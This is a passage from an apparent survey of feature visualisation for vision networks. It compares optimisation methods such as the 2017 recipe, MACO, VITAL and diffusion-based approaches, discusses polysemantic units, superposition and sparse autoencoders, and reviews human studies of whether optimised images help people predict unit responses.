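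Olah and colleagues choose coordinates in which the features of ordinary photographs are uncorrelated and equally strong. Neighbouring pixels are correlated in much the same way everywhere in an image, and a mathematical result, the convolution theorem, implies that in this case the strengths of the wave patterns are uncorrelated. They therefore search over wave patterns, the Fourier basis, and scale each frequency to equal energy:

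x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

Here z is the list of adjustable coordinates, w is the list of weights, one for each frequency, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and F⁻¹ converts the waves back to pixels. The weights are larger for low frequencies, so broad shapes appear early. Red, green and blue are still correlated, so the researchers measure this correlation on the training images and replace the three colours with uncorrelated mixtures.

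The images improved greatly and developed faster. It is unclear whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also steer it to better maxima. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as the researchers increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it was merely slow. But with every other constraint switched off, the new coordinates still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns.

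### The 2017 recipe

*Feature Visualization* combines this basis with random transformations. Most of its images come from 2,560 steps of Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each coordinate, with a learning rate of 0.05. At every step the program transforms the image as follows:

1. Add a border of 16 pixels.
2. Shift the image by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random.
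4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the border.

Researchers still use these constraints. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies them to find images whose activations point in a chosen direction within a layer, and notes that optimising without the transformations often produces artefacts like those in adversarial examples. *SALVE* combines L2 and total variation penalties with random transformations.

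The constraints also depend on the kind of image expected. Park and colleagues, whose networks were trained on microscope images, searched in the Fourier basis for 2,048 steps and penalised the absolute values of the pixels, which keeps the background dark. Most values z in Stable Diffusion's compressed images lie between −3 and 3, and the decoder produces glaring colours if they go much beyond this range. Szokalski and Modrzejewski therefore penalised the average of ReLU(|z| − 3)², which is zero when all values are within the range and rises steeply as they move outside it.

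They also found that the best settings depend on the unit. Single channels needed some total variation penalty and gradient smoothing, but the same smoothing spoiled the images for sparse autoencoder features. Even with tuned settings, two channels gave confusing images while reaching activations of 14.3 and 11.7, far above their normal ranges of 3 to 5 and 2.5 to 3.5. This means a high activation does not show that a visualisation has worked.

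### MACO: fixing the magnitudes and searching over the phases

The 2017 recipe works on GoogLeNet and VGG but fails on many later networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write that deeper networks need more and stronger transformations, and that for modern ones no number of transformations is enough. To find out why, they used a vision transformer to optimise ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then averaged the strength of each frequency across the images. These images had much more high-frequency energy than real photographs, a difference the researchers did not see with older networks such as VGG.

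Their explanation is that the extra weight on low frequencies is not enough when a network is very deep. This fits the argument about preconditioning, because the new coordinates delay the high frequencies without preventing them. A gradient that pushes towards high frequencies persistently enough will eventually make them dominate. The measurement shows that they do dominate, but it does not identify what in the deeper networks produces the push.

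The method that Fel and colleagues propose, magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), forbids the excess outright. Each wave pattern has a magnitude r, which is the strength of its stripes, and a phase φ, which is where the light stripes lie. MACO sets the magnitudes to their average over the ImageNet photographs and never changes them. Only the phases are free:

φ* = argmax E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))))]

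The choice is based on experiments showing that people recognise objects mainly by the phases. If two photographs swap magnitudes but keep their phases, each still looks largely like itself.

By Parseval's theorem, the sum of the squared pixel values equals the sum of the squared Fourier magnitudes, up to a constant factor. Fixing the magnitudes therefore also fixes the length of the image, which was Erhan and colleagues' original constraint. MACO is much stricter, since it fixes the contrast at every frequency separately. It has no λ to tune and only half as many numbers to optimise. The search takes 256 steps and needs two random transformations, which are added noise and crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average.

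The constraint also forces MACO to include every frequency at its usual strength, even those the unit does not respond to. Fel and colleagues hide irrelevant areas by averaging the input gradients over the whole search, much as SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of an input, and making the image transparent where the average is small.

They compared MACO with the 2017 recipe and with direct pixel optimisation using the recipe's ten transformations, on 500 class images for each of three networks. The plausibility distance measures how far an image lies from real photographs of its class in the network's own intermediate layers. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the whole set of images with real ones, using the features of a separate classifier. Lower is better for both. Transferability is the share of images that other classifiers assign to the intended class, averaged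 here over six classifiers.

| Network | Measure | Pixels | 2017 recipe | MACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | Plausibility distance | 1866 | 1815 | 1473 |
| | FID | 247 | 250 | 231 |
| | Transferability | – | 40% | 81% |
| ViT | Plausibility distance | 1920 | 1817 | 1097 |
| | FID | 269 | 258 | 242 |
| | Transferability | – | 40% | 64% |
| ResNetV2 | Plausibility distance | 1933 | 1837 | 1248 |
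| | FID | 346 | 318 | 313 |
| | Transferability | – | 38% | 91% |

MACO scores better in every comparison, and people who saw its images also predicted units' responses better than people who saw images made with the 2017 recipe. The gains in FID are modest, though, and almost zero for ResNetV2. Transferability is the most persuasive of the three measures, because it shows that the images contain something other networks also associate with the class.

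A further experiment on FlexiViT shows how much of this comes from the transformations. MACO had an FID of 211 with everything in place and 324.5 without the transparency mask, the crops and the noise, which is worse than the 2017 recipe without its transformations (312.5). Fixing the magnitudes is therefore not enough by itself. Of the three transformations, the crops made the largest difference. The class score rose from about 5 to 11.7 as the researchers removed the transformations, so the images that looked more natural excited the unit less.

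### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) found that MACO still produces repetitive, hard-to-read patterns on modern networks. Its method searches for an image whose spread of activations, in each channel of several layers, is similar to that of real reference images, instead of maximising the activation. The reference images are photographs of the class or, for a hidden unit, the image patches that excite it most. The method also applies mild L2 and total variation penalties.

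To compare the spreads, they match activations by rank. Suppose a channel has the activations (3, 0, 1) at three positions of the optimised image and (0, 5, 2) in a reference image. Ranked from largest to smallest, the activations 3, 1 and 0 have the targets 5, 2 and 0. The average squared difference is (4 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 1.7, and its gradient shows how to change the image. An image that repeats a motif everywhere has too many high activations in some channel, so the search removes copies. But the comparison ignores where in a channel the activations occur. That may be partly why the method has trouble with complex spatial arrangements, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

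Matching activations could bring irrelevant content back. If a unit detects beaks and the reference patches also show grass, matching their activations will push the image towards showing grass too. For hidden units, the method therefore multiplies each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, calculated by tracing the unit's response back through the network.

They compared the class images with those made by the 2017 recipe's Fourier method, by MACO and by DeepInversion, which also uses statistics of real images. They measured how often the network itself classified the images correctly, and did the same for CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text.

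| Network | Method | Right class, network itself | Right class, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| | MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| | DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| | VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| | Real photographs | – | 69.1% |
| ViT-L-16 | Fourier | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| | MACO | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| | VITAL | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| | Real photographs | – | 64.8% |

The CLIP results matter most because CLIP wasn't used to make the images. In a study with 58 people, participants' descriptions of VITAL images were also closer to the true class than their descriptions of the other images. Success on the network itself is less surprising, because VITAL copies the activations that real images of the class produce.

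MACO's low scores are hard to reconcile with its own benchmark, in which other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of its ResNetV2 images. In the test by Görgün and colleagues, ResNet50 recognised fewer than a third of the MACO images made to excite it. The two studies used different networks, and their images were 224 pixels wide, while those of Fel and colleagues were 512. Rankings of these methods evidently depend a good deal on the settings.

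MACO remains in use, for example in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*. It needs only an average spectrum, whereas VITAL needs suitable reference images for every unit. If those references show only one of the things that excite a unit, VITAL's optimised image will show only that one as well.

### Learned generators

The strongest constraint is to let a second network draw the image. In 2016 Nguyen and other researchers trained a generator G to turn a list of 4,096 numbers, called a code, into a realistic picture. The codes came from one of CaffeNet's own layers, and the generator learned to recover the photograph that had produced each code. To visualise a unit, one then searches for the best code h instead of the best pixels:

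h* = argmax [a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖²]

The gradient passes back through the network under study to the picture, then through the generator to the code. Changing one number in the code alters many pixels together, in ways the generator learned from photographs. The generator can hardly produce static, because it has no code for it. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues judge that the results have more natural colours and better overall structure than those of six earlier methods, but lack variety. The results resemble the nine real images that most activate the unit.

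A follow-up from 2017, Plug and Play Generative Networks, put the whole approach in terms of probability. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of p(x|y), the probability of an image given its class, equals log p(x) + log p(y|x) minus a constant. One can therefore draw images of a class by repeating the step

x ← x + ε₁ · ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + noise

The classifier supplies the first gradient, and a learned model of images supplies the second. The noise makes the results more varied. In practice the method takes these steps on the code instead of the pixels.

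The simpler methods omit or replace parts of this formula. Setting ε₂ = 0 and removing the noise gives plain gradient ascent on the log-probability of the class. Replacing −log p(x) with a penalty λR(x) gives regularised activation maximisation. A total variation penalty then amounts to a crude model of photographs in which only roughness makes an image unlikely.

Zhou and colleagues add that even a perfect p(x) would not make the single best image representative. Suppose an image had 10,000 independent pixel values, each drawn from a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The most probable image would be blank, with a length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) of 0. Yet nearly every image drawn at random would have a length close to √10,000 = 100. This is another reason they sample images instead of searching for one maximum.

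### Diffusion models

Recent methods replace the 2016 generator with a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, steer this model through its text prompt:

1. A language model, BERT, fills in the blanks of a fixed sentence.
2. Stable Diffusion draws a picture from the completed sentence.
3. The classifier under study processes the picture.
4. The gradient of the class's log-probability passes back through all three models and adjusts a list of numbers in front of the sentence, which influences the words that BERT chooses next.

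This gradient was very weak by the time it reached the start, so the researchers added a second objective that rewards BERT for repeating words that have worked well so far. Optimising the words for one class takes about ten minutes. The resulting picture comes with a description, because the prompt consists of ordinary words.

The researchers counted how many of 100 pictures the classifier assigned to the target class, and averaged the counts over 30 ImageNet classes. The average was 75.4 for DEXTER's prompts, 64.7 for the plain class name, 59.9 for descriptions written by ChatGPT, and 39.8 for prompts from DiffExplainer, an earlier method of this kind. For the 15 classes that the classifier recognises by the object itself, the class name did almost as well as DEXTER (86.4 against DEXTER's 87.9). Nearly all the gain came from the 15 classes for which the classifier relies on incidental cues,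 where the class name scored 43.1 and DEXTER 63.0. Such a method is most useful for these classes, because the class name doesn't show what the classifier has learned. For the class "dog sled", for example, none of the network's five most important features involved a sled.

A prompt can convey only what words can describe, which seriously limits its use for hidden units. EnergyDPS, a method by Zhou and colleagues, uses no words. At each step of removing noise, the program predicts the finished picture, computes how the unit's activation on it would change, and adjusts the process towards a higher activation. They tested it on 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3, a large vision model, with settings that gave MACO, DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS similar activations. Four people rated how clearly each set of pictures showed a common theme, on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, compared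 with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. EnergyDPS is slower than MACO and needs more memory.

### Details that come from the generator

A generator can reintroduce the coincidental correlations that optimisation was meant to remove. In the earlier example, a unit responds only to stripes, x₁, but every photograph contains an equal amount of grass, x₂. Optimising the pixels directly added only stripes. A generator trained on those photographs, however, can produce only images of the form G(h) = (h, h). Raising h activates the unit more strongly but adds stripes and grass equally. The resulting image looks natural, but half of its content has no effect on the unit.

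Zhou and colleagues steered a diffusion model's pictures towards both a high activation of one feature and a fixed text prompt. As they increased the prompt's influence, the pictures' match with it rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and their content changed completely, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Pictures with very different content can therefore activate a feature about equally, so the activation does not show which parts of a picture matter. Görgün and colleagues avoided generators for this reason. Fel and colleagues excluded them from their benchmark because realistic pictures score higher on it, and a generator produces those regardless of what the network has learned.

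Constraining images too strongly to look realistic can also hide what a model relies on. If a classifier uses a fine texture that people rarely notice, an image restricted to natural frequencies may not show it. Fel and colleagues concede that a visualisation may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal a misleading cue, and that it would then score worse on their own measures. Zhou and colleagues also accept that favouring natural images may miss evidence that matters to the model.

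So neither a high activation nor a natural appearance shows that a particular detail belongs to the unit. A direct test is to change the detail and measure the activation again. Carnemolla and colleagues did this for the written reports that DEXTER produces about a classifier. When they added the most prominent visual cue from each report to the prompt, the class activation rose, which supports those particular cues. They also started some searches with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and the search still recovered features of the right class. This shows that a bad starting word does little harm, but Stable Diffusion may still add details of its own to a picture of a tiger.

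## Units that respond to several different things

Regularisers make an optimised image easier to recognise, but a single image may not show everything a unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* gives two examples from InceptionV1. Unit 9 in layer mixed5a responds to several kinds of ball. It is multifaceted, meaning that it detects one concept with many appearances. Unit 55 in layer mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. It is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to things that have no obvious connection. A single optimised image can hide either property, because gradient ascent stops at one local maximum.

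The remedy for a multifaceted unit is to make more images. More images of a polysemantic unit would show what it responds to, but would also raise the question of whether a single neuron is the right thing to visualise.

### Measuring how far the best image can change

One early approach was to find a unit's best image and then work out which changes to it matter least. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks* does this with second derivatives, extending a method that Berkes and Wiskott had developed for units with quadratic outputs. Let x* be the best image of length 1, g the input gradient there, and H the table of second derivatives (the Hessian). If we rotate x* by a small angle t towards another image v, also of length 1 and at right angles to x*, the activation becomes approximately

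h(x*) + ½t²(v·Hv − g·x*)

Only v·Hv depends on the choice of v, so the activation falls least in the directions where v·Hv is largest. The eigenvectors of H give these directions.

For example, suppose a unit computes x₁² + 0.9x₂² + 0.1x₃². Its best input of length 1 is (1, 0, 0), with an activation of 1. Rotating this input by 30 degrees towards x₂ lowers the activation only to 0.975, while rotating it towards x₃ lowers it to 0.775. The unit responds to x₂ almost as strongly as to x₁, which we can see from the second derivatives but not from the best input, where x₂ is 0.

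The researchers applied this to a one-layer network trained on small greyscale photographs. One unit responded most strongly to a Gabor filter, and its response fell least when the filter was shifted, rotated or rescaled. The response fell fastest when the filter's edges rotated in opposite directions, which suggests that the unit is sensitive to whether the edges are parallel. Units with random weights sometimes responded most strongly to similar images, but their invariances were often messy.

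Zeiler and Fergus objected that the invariances of higher layers are far too complex for a quadratic approximation. The approximation is also local, so it can miss a second peak. Suppose a unit computes max(x₁, 0.95x₂), where x₁ is the amount of cat in an image and x₂ the amount of car. Near (1, 0) its output is x₁, so the derivative with respect to x₂ is zero there, even though the input (0, 1) gives an activation of 0.95. Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet pictures of a channel's nine strongest activations can reveal separate peaks if they appear among the nine.

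### Starting from clusters of real images

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* uses real images only to choose where the search starts. To visualise a class unit of CaffeNet, it takes the roughly 1,300 training images of that class and proceeds as follows:

1. Record the 4,096 activations that each image produces in the layer before the class scores.
2. Compress these activations to 50 numbers per image, then to a position on a two-dimensional map that keeps similar images close together.
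3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Run activation maximisation from each average.

The starting points for "bell pepper" led to separate images of red, yellow and green peppers, alone or in groups. Those for "grocery store" led to rows of produce, a checkout and a shopfront seen from the car park. The network classified some of the produce images more confidently as "custard apple" or "fig" than as "grocery store".

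When the researchers started from a blend of two photographs from different clusters, the search often moved to one kind of image or the other and seldom produced a hybrid. This fits the idea that a class score has several separate peaks. But starting near one kind of image does not guarantee a result of that kind. For example, starting from a stuffed pepper produced a whole one. The network may ignore the stuffing, or whole peppers may be easier for the search to reach. The researchers also chose the number of clusters by hand, so ten images do not mean that the unit has ten facets.

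For each hidden unit, the method clusters the 1,000 images or patches that activate it most, drawn from 50,000 validation images. Units in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets, but from the third layer upwards the facets varied more and more. In the fully connected layers, the results were harder to interpret. One unit's image looked like a turtle combined with a scuba diver, and its top 15 photographs also included whales and sharks. The unit may detect "something underwater", or it may be a mixture of separate detectors. The researchers tried two ways of tracing the activation back to the pixels, but neither showed which explanation was right. Whether a unit is multifaceted or polysemantic therefore depends partly on whether a person can think of a concept that covers everything it responds to.

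### Pushing the images apart

*Feature Visualization* found a simpler way to get variety, which is to optimise several images at once and reward them for being different. For each image, the program computes a Gram matrix, a table that records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active in the same places:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(p)·aⱼ(p), summed over all positions p

Here aᵢ(p) is the activation of channel i at position p. The diversity term compares the tables of every pair of images a and b:

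C = −Σ (G_a · G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖)

Each table is treated as one long list of numbers, so each term in the sum is the cosine of the angle between two lists. The search maximises the unit's activation on all the images plus this term.

Suppose a layer has one channel for stripes and one for curves. An image with stripes on the left and curves on the right has the table (1, 0, 0, 1). Swapping the two sides gives the same table and a cosine of 1, so the term doesn't reward moving the patterns. If stripes and curves both appear on the left, the table is (1, 1, 1, 1) and its cosine with the first table is about 0.71, so the term rewards combining patterns in new ways.

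This term produced the further images that showed a unit in mixed4a to be a fur detector. The first image looked like the top of a dog's head, but some of the later ones had no eyes and one had upward curves. For the ball unit, the term produced images of several types of ball.

However, the diversity term rewards any difference between the images, even one that doesn't affect the unit. If a unit responds only to stripes, adding grass to one image and not to another increases diversity while barely changing the activation. The researchers saw unrelated details such as eyes appear for this reason. The differences can also be unnatural, with footballs blending into golf balls or tennis balls. Clusters of real images separate such types more cleanly, but they may be less useful for predicting how the network behaves on other data.

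### Directions instead of neurons

With the diversity term, the images for unit 55 in mixed4e showed cats, foxes and cars. The researchers concluded that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. An alternative is to visualise combinations of them. If a layer has n neurons, its activations for an input x are a list of n numbers, a(x), which can be treated as a point in an n-dimensional activation space. Each neuron is one axis of this space, and a weighted mixture of neurons is a direction. Activation maximisation works for any direction v, since the search can maximise v·a(x) as easily as a single activation. For example, when the researchers added a neuron for black and white to one for mosaics, they got a black-and-white mosaic.

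But there are infinitely many directions, and it is not obvious that neurons are better than the rest. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared neurons with random directions in a digit classifier and in AlexNet, collecting the held-out images that activated each one most strongly. The images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as those for neurons, so they concluded that individual neurons have no special meaning. They judged this by eye, and their descriptions were generous, such as "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke" for one random direction in the digit classifier.

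In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this judgement with a measurement. They gathered images in which people had outlined examples of 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts and textures. For each channel, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared these areas with the outlined ones. A channel counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap between its marked areas and the concept's outlined areas was more than 4% of the total area they covered together.

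They then randomly rotated the activation space of the fifth convolutional layer, which has 256 channels, in an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The rotation lost no information, since the next layer could undo it and give the same answers, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced that number by less.

This is stronger evidence than a visual comparison, although it counts only concepts in the labelled collection. *Feature Visualization* reconciles the two findings by reporting that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons. A likely reason is that a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so a layer's own axes are not interchangeable with other directions. Although neurons seem easier to interpret than random directions, some other set of directions could be clearer still.

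### More features than neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are almost at right angles. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the drawback as interference between features, which may be worth accepting if each feature is rarely active and the nonlinear steps can remove some of the noise.

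Four neurons, A to D, can store six features if each feature uses a different pair:

| Feature | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Cat | A and B |
| Fox | A and C |
| Car | A and D |
| Ball | B and C |
| Tower | B and D |
| Grass | C and D |

Suppose each feature, when present, adds 0.71 (1/√2) to both of its neurons, and we read it out by adding the two activations and multiplying by 0.71. If an image contains only a cat, the readout for "cat" is 1. The four features that share one neuron with it get 0.5, and "grass" gets 0. Subtracting 0.5 and applying a ReLU leaves only the cat. But if the image contains a cat and grass, all four neurons are equally active and all six readouts are 1. The scheme works only if features seldom occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes more generally that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical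 ones may need cleaner directions.

Neuron A, like unit 55, responds to cats, foxes and cars. If we could choose the amount of each feature freely, keeping the length of the vector of amounts fixed, the best input for A would contain equal amounts of all three, 0.58 of each. The best input for the "cat" direction would contain 0.71 of cat and 0.35 of each of the four features that share a neuron with it. This input would show cat more clearly, but interference would still mix in the other four features.

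*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studied the idea in very small networks, notes that the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 grows with depth. Superposition would explain this, because high-level features such as floppy ears are rarer than the simple edges that early layers detect. However, a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition, because a network may also just spread its features over several neurons, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains. For example, when Bau and colleagues rotated a layer, the rotation mixed the concepts without adding any.

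### Sparse autoencoder features as targets

Neither explanation says which directions to visualise. The usual way to find them is now to train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations a. One common version computes

z = TopK(W(a − b) + c)

â = Vz + b

The list z has many more entries than a. TopK keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the tables W and V and the biases b and c to make the reconstruction â as close as possible to a. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of V is its direction. In the four-neuron example, the six readouts do the same job as W and c, with a ReLU instead of TopK. To visualise a feature, one treats the first step as an extra layer of the network and searches for an image that maximises one entry of z.

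In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's early layers. The autoencoders revealed curve detectors that were missing from the set known from single neurons. They also split some polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, made optimised images of features in the middle layers (mixed4a to mixed4e), including ones for animals facing left or right and for particular breeds of dog. The images tended to be so abstract that Bozoukov relied on photographs that activated the features to varying degrees to interpret them. The images and photographs matched more often than not, but Bozoukov does not report how often.

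### Testing the images and the features

*SALVE* also tests whether the network uses a feature. Optimising an image for a "golf ball" feature in the image classifier ResNet-18 produced circular shapes and then the dimpled texture of a golf ball. Heat maps located the feature on the ball in a real photograph. For a "church" feature, weakening the final-layer weights in proportion to the feature's direction reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on the other nine classes. The edits show that the feature's direction matters to the classification, but they do not test whether each detail of an optimised image belongs to the feature.

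Another check is to give the optimised image back to the classifier. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* did this for 1,000 photographs, using images made from either the six neurons or the six sparse autoencoder features that contributed most to each classification. The table shows how often the classifier gave such an image the same label as the photograph.

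| Classifier | Images from neurons | Images from sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 79% | 48% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 8% | 89% |

The features greatly improved the results for the two transformers but worsened them for the three convolutional networks. Neurons can therefore be adequate targets in one kind of network and nearly useless in another. But because each image combines six features, the test does not show whether any single feature has a clear meaning.

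In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well people could predict where single features are active. They used almost 6,000 sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers. Participants saw an image optimised for a feature with MACO, nine photographs that excite it, and heat maps of where it is active. They then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. On a scale where 50 means a place with average activation, the median score ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a ViT trained on labelled photographs. When other participants described features in words, they were most confident about those of DINOv2, despite its having the lowest click score. People can evidently learn something about these features, but participants always saw the three kinds of evidence together, so the contribution of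 the optimised image is unknown.

It is also unclear how much the features reflect the network under study rather than the autoencoder used to find them. Colin and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder for each model from different random starting weights, and counted features as matching if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. They found matches for 84% of DINOv2's features but only 50% of CLIP's. Leaving out the unmatched features changed the median click scores by at most 3.3 points, so people could locate the remaining features about as well as the full set. But an optimised image of an unmatched feature may reflect the autoencoder's random starting weights as much as the network.

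The standard quality measures do not resolve this. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model use captions of image patches to guess what a feature detects, then predict the feature's activations on other patches. They scored each feature by the correlation between its predicted and real activations, and validated this method in a study with people. Standard measures, such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations and how few features it uses at a time, did not correlate with this score or with one another.

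## Do optimised images help people predict a unit's behaviour?

Researchers make optimised images so that people can understand a network, but most of the tests described so far relied on other networks or on the researchers' own eyes. One can also test the images on people directly. If an image shows what a unit responds to, someone who has seen it should predict the unit's response to new images better than someone who has not. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the difference explanation utility:

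utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

The second term matters because people can sometimes guess well without any help.

### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first test of this kind on hidden units. In each question, the participant sees two photographs, one that excites a channel of InceptionV1 very strongly and one that excites it very little, and has to pick the one that excites it strongly. Random guessing is right 50% of the time. The participant also sees nine reference images that excite the channel strongly and nine that excite it very little. These references are either other photographs or images optimised with the 2017 recipe.

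In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with optimised references, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% with no references. Optimised references therefore improved accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points, and photographs by roughly 40. People also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with optimised references, and were more often very confident. A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of references.

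| References shown | Optimised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: nine strongest and nine weakest | 82% | 92% |
| Experiment 2: nine strongest and nine weakest | 72% | 91% |
| Experiment 2: the single strongest | 65% | 73% |

Photographs helped participants more than optimised images did in every version of the experiment. People with experience of convolutional networks did not do significantly better than lay people. Participants scored slightly higher on channels that Olah and colleagues had singled out as easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not significant. Participants disagreed about how intuitive the optimised images were, and a few found them exhausting.

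One objection is that the two photographs in each question come from the extremes of the channel's activation, as the reference photographs do. If a channel's strongest photographs mostly show birds, a participant can match a bird with other birds without knowing whether the channel responds to beaks, feathers or blue sky. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of an explanation is to show how units behave on natural images, and that supporters of optimised images claim these images do so more precisely.

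This is a good reply if we want to know which references help someone predict a unit's response to ordinary photographs, but it doesn't show which ones reveal the cause of the response. If stripes and grass always appear together, as in the earlier example, someone who mistook a stripe detector for a grass detector would still answer every question correctly.

### Covering part of a photograph

The main argument for optimised images is that they separate what causes a response from what accompanies it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by asking people to predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly excites a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered in a plain colour. They placed the square where it lowered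 the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that excites the channel more. Since both copies show the same scene, matching images by subject, such as birds with birds, no longer helps.

The experiment collected more than 12,000 trials from 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers. Each crowdworker saw one of five kinds of reference:

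- nine optimised images
- nine photographs that strongly excite the channel
- a mixture of five photographs and four optimised images
- photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that matters most to the channel
- no references at all

People were right about 67% of the time with optimised images, 66% to 67% with the other references, and 60% with none. Only the no-reference condition differed significantly from the others. Optimised images therefore improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points over having no references, and photographs did just as well.

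People do better than chance without references because some positions of the square are more likely to matter than others. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remains visible gives the right answer about 63% of the time, as does choosing the copy in which the square hides the less varied area, such as a patch of sky. People who saw nine optimised images scored only about four percentage points higher than these simple rules.

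The results count against the claim that optimised images give people a special grasp of causes. They are weaker evidence that all the references are equally informative, because the test may not be sensitive enough to distinguish them. Even the blurred photographs, which show directly which patch matters, did not help more than the others. The two researchers who had designed the task scored only one to six points higher than the crowdworkers. The square is also large and fixed in size, so it often covers several features at once, and knowing exactly which one the unit detects may not help much. However, people tended to score higher when the two copies differed more in activation.

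Another defence of optimised images is that researchers normally look at them alongside dataset examples. If the two kinds complemented each other, participants should have done better with the mixed references than with either kind alone, but they didn't. However, participants had only seconds per question and couldn't investigate further. Olah and colleagues, by contrast, formed a guess about the fur detector from optimised images and then checked it against photographs. No experiment described here tests that way of working.

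### Larger and newer networks

The 2017 recipe was designed around InceptionV1, a network from 2014. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph test on nine networks, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some had been trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. Researchers had reason to hope that larger networks would be easier to interpret, because with more units, fewer features might have to share each one. The study collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed its quality checks.

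They found no benefit from larger networks or more training data. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on all nine networks, and slightly lower on the newest designs than on InceptionV1. People did better with photographs than with optimised images on every network where the researchers tested both. They left the vision transformers out of this comparison because they knew of no sound way to make optimised images for them.

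To rule out poor optimisation as the explanation, the researchers tuned the settings for each unit to make the images as varied as possible, while requiring them to excite the unit at least as much as any photograph. The images may still have been hard to read. Results from a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial examples support this interpretation. It gave significantly better results with optimised images than the ordinary ResNet-50, presumably because its gradients contain less noise. Even for this network, photographs were far more helpful.

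The researchers also made the questions harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of activation, while keeping the same references. Scores with reference photographs dropped sharply, and scores with optimised images fell almost to 50%. The original test therefore overstates how much both kinds of reference help. Seeing what activates a unit most gives people only a limited idea of how it responds to images that activate it slightly less.

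### Testing MACO and VITAL on people

These studies tested only the 2017 recipe, and later methods produce clearer images. Fel and colleagues ran an occlusion test of MACO, which fixes the contrast at each frequency to that of natural photographs. They recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance. The other 174 saw MACO images with the transparency mask, MACO images without it, images from the 2017 recipe, or no reference images. Each person answered 57 questions, covering 19 ImageNet classes in each of three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer).

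The position of the second square mattered a great deal. In a pilot with 42 people, the researchers followed the 2021 design and put the square where the activation stayed highest. It often landed on the background, and people who saw no references were right 83% of the time. For the main experiment, the researchers moved it onto another object or a different part of the same one.

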